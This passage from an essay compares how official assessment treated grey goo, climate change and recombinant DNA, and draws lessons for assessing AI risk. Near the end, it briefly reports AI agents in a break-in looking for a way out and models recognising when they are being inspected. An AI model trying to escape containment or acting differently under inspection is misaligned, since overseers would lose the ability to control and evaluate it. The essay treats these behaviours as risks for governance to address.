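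Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. An earlier House version had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's term, was feasible. The final Act replaced this with "molecular self-assembly", which chemists already practised. But it also called for a study of responsible development, whose topics included the extreme scenario of self-replicating machines and their release into the environment.

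In July 2004, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported to the British government on nanotechnology. They discussed grey goo in an annex and found no evidence that anyone would be able to build the self-replicating machines it would require in the foreseeable future. Their main concern was with tiny manufactured particles, which companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen. A material can become more reactive, or reach new parts of the body, when its particles are small enough. The two academies wanted regulators to treat such particles as new chemicals, and industry to avoid releasing them into the environment until researchers knew more.

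Scientists could measure the danger from tiny particles. In 2008 a team led from Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into the abdomens of mice caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos. The following year the European Union passed a law requiring cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials with the word "nano". Within about five years of the exchange of letters, officials' concern about nanotechnology had shifted from machines that might consume the world to particles that might damage the lungs.

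### Refuted or inconvenient?

In *Bounding an emerging technology* (2011), Sarah Kaplan and Joanna Radin focus less on who was right in the Drexler–Smalley exchange than on how the two men came to represent the whole debate about nanotechnology. Researchers held a wide range of uncertain views about what the technology might do, and Kaplan and Radin show that the magazine that published the exchange actively helped reduce these to two opposed positions. They use the term "para-scientific media" for such publications, which stay close to scientific journals but also address business and policy readers. Whoever defined nanotechnology also influenced whose work counted as part of it, who could speak for it and who received funding.

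Their study is good evidence that the field had non-scientific reasons to push Drexler out. It can't show that Smalley was wrong, since his conclusion may have been true as well as convenient for the field.

The answer seems to depend on which version of the scenario one means. Drexler himself made the best argument against an accidental catastrophe. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that factories working at the molecular scale would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. A machine that could feed on its surroundings would be very hard to design, and a manufacturer would have no use for it. An accident is therefore unlikely, because nobody would build such a machine without intending to.

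But someone might build a self-replicating machine on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler did not rule that out. Smalley did not refute it either, because his objection applied to one way of building an assembler, and bacteria show that molecular machinery can copy itself. The US National Academies studied molecular manufacturing in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would eventually be able to do. That uncertainty justifies low priority and modest research, but not a claim that such a machine will never exist. The accidental scenario was rejected because the arguments against it were stronger, but the deliberate one faded mostly because people stopped paying attention to it, which suited nearly everyone who wanted funding at the time.

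Officials lost little by this, because the particles were a real problem and, more than twenty years later, nobody has built an assembler. The Royal Society and its partner also recommended a group to look out for risks from new technologies. It would have been better still if they had named the result that would reopen the question, such as a laboratory machine that builds a working copy of itself from simple chemicals.

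Grey goo is a poor guide to whether fears about losing control of AI will also fade, because the circumstances are very different. In 2003 no company was trying to build a self-replicating assembler, and most leading researchers called it impossible. Today the richest AI companies are trying to build systems that surpass people, and several of their leaders say that the result could be catastrophic. Copying is also much easier for software. Drexler's machines could not have copied themselves until someone solved very hard problems in chemistry, whereas a program needs only access to its own files and another computer to run on.

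## Climate change and recombinant DNA: what official assessment covered and left out

Officials stopped worrying about grey goo before anyone had built an assembler, but they took climate change and recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another) much more seriously and set up lasting procedures to manage both. These two cases show how official assessment can treat the worst outcomes once a risk has been accepted as a governance problem.

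### The fear of crying wolf

In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer might open over the Arctic that spring. They had found high levels of chlorine monoxide, which helps destroy ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. A *Washington Times* editorial accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic hole comparable to some Antarctic ones formed in 2011.

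Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues use this episode in *Climate change prediction* (2013) to illustrate a habit they call "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one, and fear of public attack adds to their caution. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses about future climate had often been more severe than those in official reports.

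The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, projected in 2001 that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. By the time of the IPCC's 2007 report, parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing much faster than scientists could explain with their models. The IPCC could not calculate how the flow of ice might speed up, so it left any speed-up out of its main estimate, a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Individual scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but an engineer who copied the range into a plan for a sea wall could easily have left out the caveat.

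The evidence for a general bias is weaker than these examples suggest. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of reviews that used much of the same data. The IPCC's first report overestimated warming and sea-level rise, and its later temperature projections were about right. Models may also lag behind a rapidly changing system for reasons unrelated to scientists' restraint. The 2007 report is still good evidence that assessors may leave out what they can't calculate, whatever their motive.

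### How often does anyone mention three degrees?

In *Betting on the best case*, Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021) counted how often IPCC reports mention each temperature and compared the counts with the probability of that much warming. They based the probabilities on a carbon dioxide concentration of 700 parts per million, which many scenarios exceed by 2100. At that level, warming of 3°C or more has about a two in three chance, but such temperatures accounted for just over 10 percent of mentions. Warming of 6°C or more has a 10 percent chance but accounted for less than 1 percent of mentions.

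Jehn, Kemp and colleagues report in *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* that the first four IPCC assessments covered temperatures above and below 2°C about equally, but only 14 percent of temperature mentions in the sixth were above 2°C. The likely reason is the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments aimed to keep warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that mentioning a target is not the same as researching it, and that most studies of climate damage assume very high emissions and about 4.3°C of warming. This is a serious weakness in the method, because counting mentions treats a sentence about the Paris target the same as a study of what 1.5°C would do.

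In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues proposed a research programme on whether climate change could cause societies to collapse or humanity to die out. They also asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its 14 special reports had covered. They noted that only 189 of the 2,143 papers in a review of climate and health research had a section on more extreme effects or on systemic risks such as famine and conflict. In *Connecting disciplines and decades*, Kelman (2022) welcomed the proposal but pointed out that disaster researchers had been studying rare extremes for decades.

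In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied that extreme scenarios already received too much attention. The highest emissions pathways, which many researchers now consider implausible, accounted for about half of the mentions of scenarios in recent IPCC reports on impacts. They also warned that apocalyptic forecasts can do harm. For example, fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy.

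*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp and colleagues, 2022) argues that a high-emissions scenario is not the same as a catastrophe. This seems right, because a study can assume 4°C of warming and calculate crop yields without asking whether hungry countries would go to war, and a fragile society might collapse at a lower temperature. The reply also offers a calculation in which disaster could arise from five sources: emissions, the Earth's response, the resulting damage, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each had an independent 99 percent chance of not causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of disaster would be about 5 percent (1 − 0.99⁵). But the 99 percent is invented, and at 99.9 percent the chance of disaster falls to 0.5 percent.

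In *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026) found the opposite bias to the one Brysse and colleagues described. They used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims, tracing claims from the IPCC's technical summaries to its summaries for policymakers and then to newspapers. At both steps, the claims moved towards the severe end of the evidence but stayed within the IPCC's accepted ranges. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, considers this the first evidence that the IPCC's own process amplifies the science.

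Both biases can exist at once, because Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with the technical reports behind them, not with what later happened. A summary of the 2007 report that stressed 59 centimetres of sea-level rise would have leaned towards the severe end of the report's range and still left out the possibility of two metres. An AI assessment could similarly sound alarming about fraud and cyberattacks but leave out loss of control.

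Worst-case scenarios can also cause trouble when scientists later revise them. When the IPCC moved away from its most extreme scenario in 2026, President Trump posted that its projections had been "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, an article by the liberal watchdog Media Matters. Researchers had often treated that scenario as the expected future without climate policy. If they had consistently called it a stress test, it would have been easier to retire.

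Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, also warned that *Climate Endgame* could make climate change seem unsolvable to the public and discourage action. Kemp and colleagues had acknowledged that research on hopeful and fearful messages gave mixed results, even when reviewers combined many studies. In an experiment published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The one designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 percent. None of the 11 increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. As in Johanna's experiment on AI, the best tone depends on what the speaker wants the audience to do.

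### Carney's horizon

In September 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London titled *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*. He argued that markets were ignoring climate change because its worst effects lay beyond the periods for which politicians, companies and central banks plan. Central banks look two to three years ahead when setting monetary policy, and financial regulators look about ten years ahead. He said that once climate change became a defining issue for financial stability, it might already be too late.

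Carney divided the danger into three kinds of financial risk: physical damage from events such as floods, claims for compensation, and sudden falls in the value of assets as the economy gives up fossil fuels. He mentioned migration and political instability only briefly. He had presented climate change almost entirely as a governance problem, and this approach got results. Carney also chaired the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, which set up a task force on climate disclosure that December. In 2017 the task force recommended that companies report how they would fare in different climate scenarios, and Britain later made versions of its recommendations compulsory for many large companies and pension schemes. In a 2022 survey, more than 80 percent of financial firms said they analysed climate scenarios, compared with less than half in 2019.

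Those survey figures appear in *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), by Trust, Joshi and colleagues, a report from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA) and the University of Exeter. The report also samples disclosures by big British investors. One calculated that its returns would be 0.2 percent a year lower if the world moved to clean energy, whether smoothly or abruptly. The fund would apparently do best if the world failed to make that move and warmed by 3°C or more, with returns only 0.1 percent a year lower, or about 4 percent of the portfolio over 40 years.

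Trust and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate a problem, so the examples don't show how common it was. Some other investors expected to lose about 1 percent a year, or a third of their portfolio over 40 years.

### How extreme warming became a small loss

Economists convert warming into lost output with a "damage function". A common version is quadratic:

loss = *a* × *T*²,

where *T* is the warming in degrees and *a* is a constant that economists estimate from past data. If the loss is 2.1 percent at 3°C, doubling the warming quadruples it to 8.4 percent. Published estimates are close to this, at 2.1 percent for 3°C and 7.9 percent for 6°C. Yet Kemp and colleagues quote academic work that calls warming above 6°C "an indisputable global catastrophe".

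The curve is so gentle because it extends the effects of slightly warmer years in the past. It leaves out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, along with mass migration and other damage that has no close precedent. The modellers' choice of method also matters a great deal. If heat only lowers the level of output, a failed transition to clean energy costs about 10 percent of global output by 2100 in one comparison. If heat also slows growth, it costs 63 percent, because the losses compound. (An economy that grows by 1 percent a year instead of 2 percent ends up less than half as large after 75 years.)

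Extreme warming could look better than preventing it because the models compared each scenario with an imaginary world that had neither warming nor an energy transition. Against that baseline, both the transition and the damage from warming counted as costs, but the models left out most of the damage. Many of the investors' calculations also stopped in 2050 or 2060, before the worst damage would occur.

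The network of central banks that publishes the most widely used scenarios had warned that its scenarios might understate the danger, and every investor in the sample said the same about its own results. But the number can influence readers more than the warning beside it. Julius Pursaill, an investment adviser quoted in the report, called the analysis "an expensive exercise of little practical value" and said few pension trustees had significantly changed their investments because of it.

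Trust and colleagues suggest working backwards from the level of warming that would completely destroy the economy. An analyst would assume that this level is, say, 6°C and draw a damage curve that reaches 100 percent there. Warming of 3°C would then reduce output by about 30 percent, or by about 80 percent if the assumed level is 4°C. These figures are no better founded than the mild ones, since nobody knows the true level. The advantage is that a board can see the assumption and argue about it, whereas the quadratic curve's equally important assumption, that no level of warming completely destroys the economy, is hidden.

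### Disclosure by 2026

Climate disclosure has spread, though some governments have cut it back. Global standards issued in 2023 replaced the task force's recommendations, and S&P Global (2026) counted 35 jurisdictions that had adopted them by July 2026. Jurisdictions with almost 60 percent of the world's output were moving towards making the climate standard compulsory, according to CIR Magazine's *Willis highlights divergence in climate reporting rules*. But in February the European Union limited its reporting law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. Britain's new standards are voluntary for now (S&P Global, 2026), although its regulator has proposed basing the rules for listed companies on them.

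The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024 and stopped defending them in court a year later, after Trump returned to office. By June 2026 it had formally proposed to rescind them, according to SustainabilityHQ's *The SEC Steps Back From Climate Rules* (2026). Climate Law Blog's *Corporate Climate Disclosures in the US and EU* describes court challenges to California's own disclosure laws. The SEC's rules were written in sober language but lost the agency's support after a change of president, which gives reason to doubt Amodei's hope that sober language about AI can survive changes in political fashion.

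The models have been slow to improve. The central banks' network raised its estimate of the loss by 2100 under current policies from 6 percent to 18 percent, and IFoA issued a formal alert in 2024 about the limits of climate scenarios. In a later report, the actuaries and Exeter urged policymakers to consider the "risk of ruin" (University of Exeter, *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate 'ruin'*). In February, Carbon Tracker (2026), a financial think tank, announced a study with Exeter that drew on more than 60 climate scientists and found that economic models were still understating physical damage.

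However, a more alarming estimate isn't necessarily better. In 2024 the central banks adopted much higher damage figures from a paper in *Nature*. The researchers retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics showed that faulty data from Uzbekistan had distorted the results.

### A monkey virus and a moratorium

Biologists dealt with recombinant DNA much faster. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can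 copy itself in bacteria.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Nobody could say how likely an epidemic was, but they did know how to decide how hard it should be for each organism to escape, so they matched the precautions to a rough estimate of the danger. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories kept at low air pressure. Biological ones included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants also agreed to put off some experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes. A session with lawyers, who warned of expensive lawsuits if anyone got hurt, helped make the participants take the task seriously.

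The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned the conclusions into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had since done millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. That record doesn't show that the precautions worked, because the experiments may have been safe without them. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it for roughly that reason. But in 1974 the scientists didn't know whether the experiments were safe, and a short delay was a small sacrifice to find out.

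Asilomar is a good example of dealing with a frightening possibility without first agreeing on how likely it was. It also shows that a pause can end, though many people who oppose one in AI development expect it to become permanent. The biologists' moratorium lasted less than a year for most experiments because they had agreed on what would replace it.

### Weapons, ethics and consent

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by saying it would not cover biological weapons or the genetic engineering of people. Berg later defended this choice, saying that those uses were still far off and that a meeting of about three days had to focus on immediate risks.

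The defence is stronger for human genetic engineering than for weapons. The Soviet Union had recently set up Biopreparat, which hid a weapons programme behind civilian research, and its scientists went on to use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. Better containment would not have stopped them, because they wanted to create such germs. Biologists at a conference probably couldn't have stopped them either, even though Soviet scientists attended. But the episode shows that a safety procedure can work well against accidents without addressing deliberate harm.

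Asilomar also left open who should decide. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. Forty years later, the historian of science J. Benjamin Hurlbut developed this criticism in the essay *Remembering the Future*. He saw the missing topics as part of a larger problem. In his view, people remember Asilomar as a model of responsibility, in which scientists decide which dangers are real and when the rest of society needs to discuss them, and the law follows. Questions about whether anyone should do the research, or what it is for, then seem premature until the technology has arrived, when they are much harder to act on.

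Berg and other defenders reply that somebody had to act quickly, that few people outside the field understood the experiments, and that journalists attended the meeting. They also credit the meeting's openness with increasing public trust. These are good arguments for the moratorium, because scientists could stop their own work faster than any legislature, but weaker arguments for letting the same people decide when to start again.

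Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried another approach in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, invoked Frankenstein, and the council asked for a moratorium. It then appointed a board of residents with no expertise in the field, who studied the evidence for months and recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards. The council agreed. One city can't prove a general rule, but the case offers some reassurance to people who fear that public involvement would lead to a ban. Talk of Frankenstein also led to a fairly careful inquiry here.

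In February 2025 about 300 people, including scientists, ethicists, historians and policy specialists, met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. This time the agenda included biological weapons, organisms designed for release outside the laboratory, and the use of AI in biology. Participants also discussed "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells. Immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, and in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists had argued that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they would be safe. Participants in the original meeting mostly discussed how to do experiments safely, whereas the debate over mirror life is about whether to create it at all. Other bodies had taken up biological weapons long before 2025, so a subject left out of one meeting can still be addressed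 elsewhere.

### Containing something that may try to get out

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting at Asilomar that produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The NIH had made its recombinant DNA guidelines a condition of its grants, but no funder did the same with the AI principles. Most recombinant DNA research in 1975 depended on public money, whereas corporate scientists already dominate advanced AI. Berg warned in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field.

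AI is also harder to contain than a weakened bacterium. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in looked for a way out, and some models recognise an inspection, neither of which a bacterium does. Sealed computers and limited access are still useful, but an assessor can't assign a model to a containment level once and assume the assignment will remain valid.

Climate scientists have a long temperature record and well-understood physics, yet investors still ended up with models in which extreme warming did little damage. AI has no equivalent of temperature, so a company asked to estimate its losses if humans lost control of AI would have even more freedom to choose a low figure. Regulators who ask for AI scenarios should therefore require at least one that starts from a disastrous outcome and works backwards to the failures that could cause it.

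If the danger from AI comes soon, it may not have the problem Carney described, of harm falling beyond decision-makers' time horizons, but there would be less time to correct a bad assessment. The actuaries published their criticism six years after the task force recommended scenario analysis, and the models were still inadequate three years after that. The organisers of Asilomar announced what they were leaving out but did not say who would deal with it. The minimum standards due under the White House Accord could list the outcomes that the auditors will not examine and name who is responsible for each.
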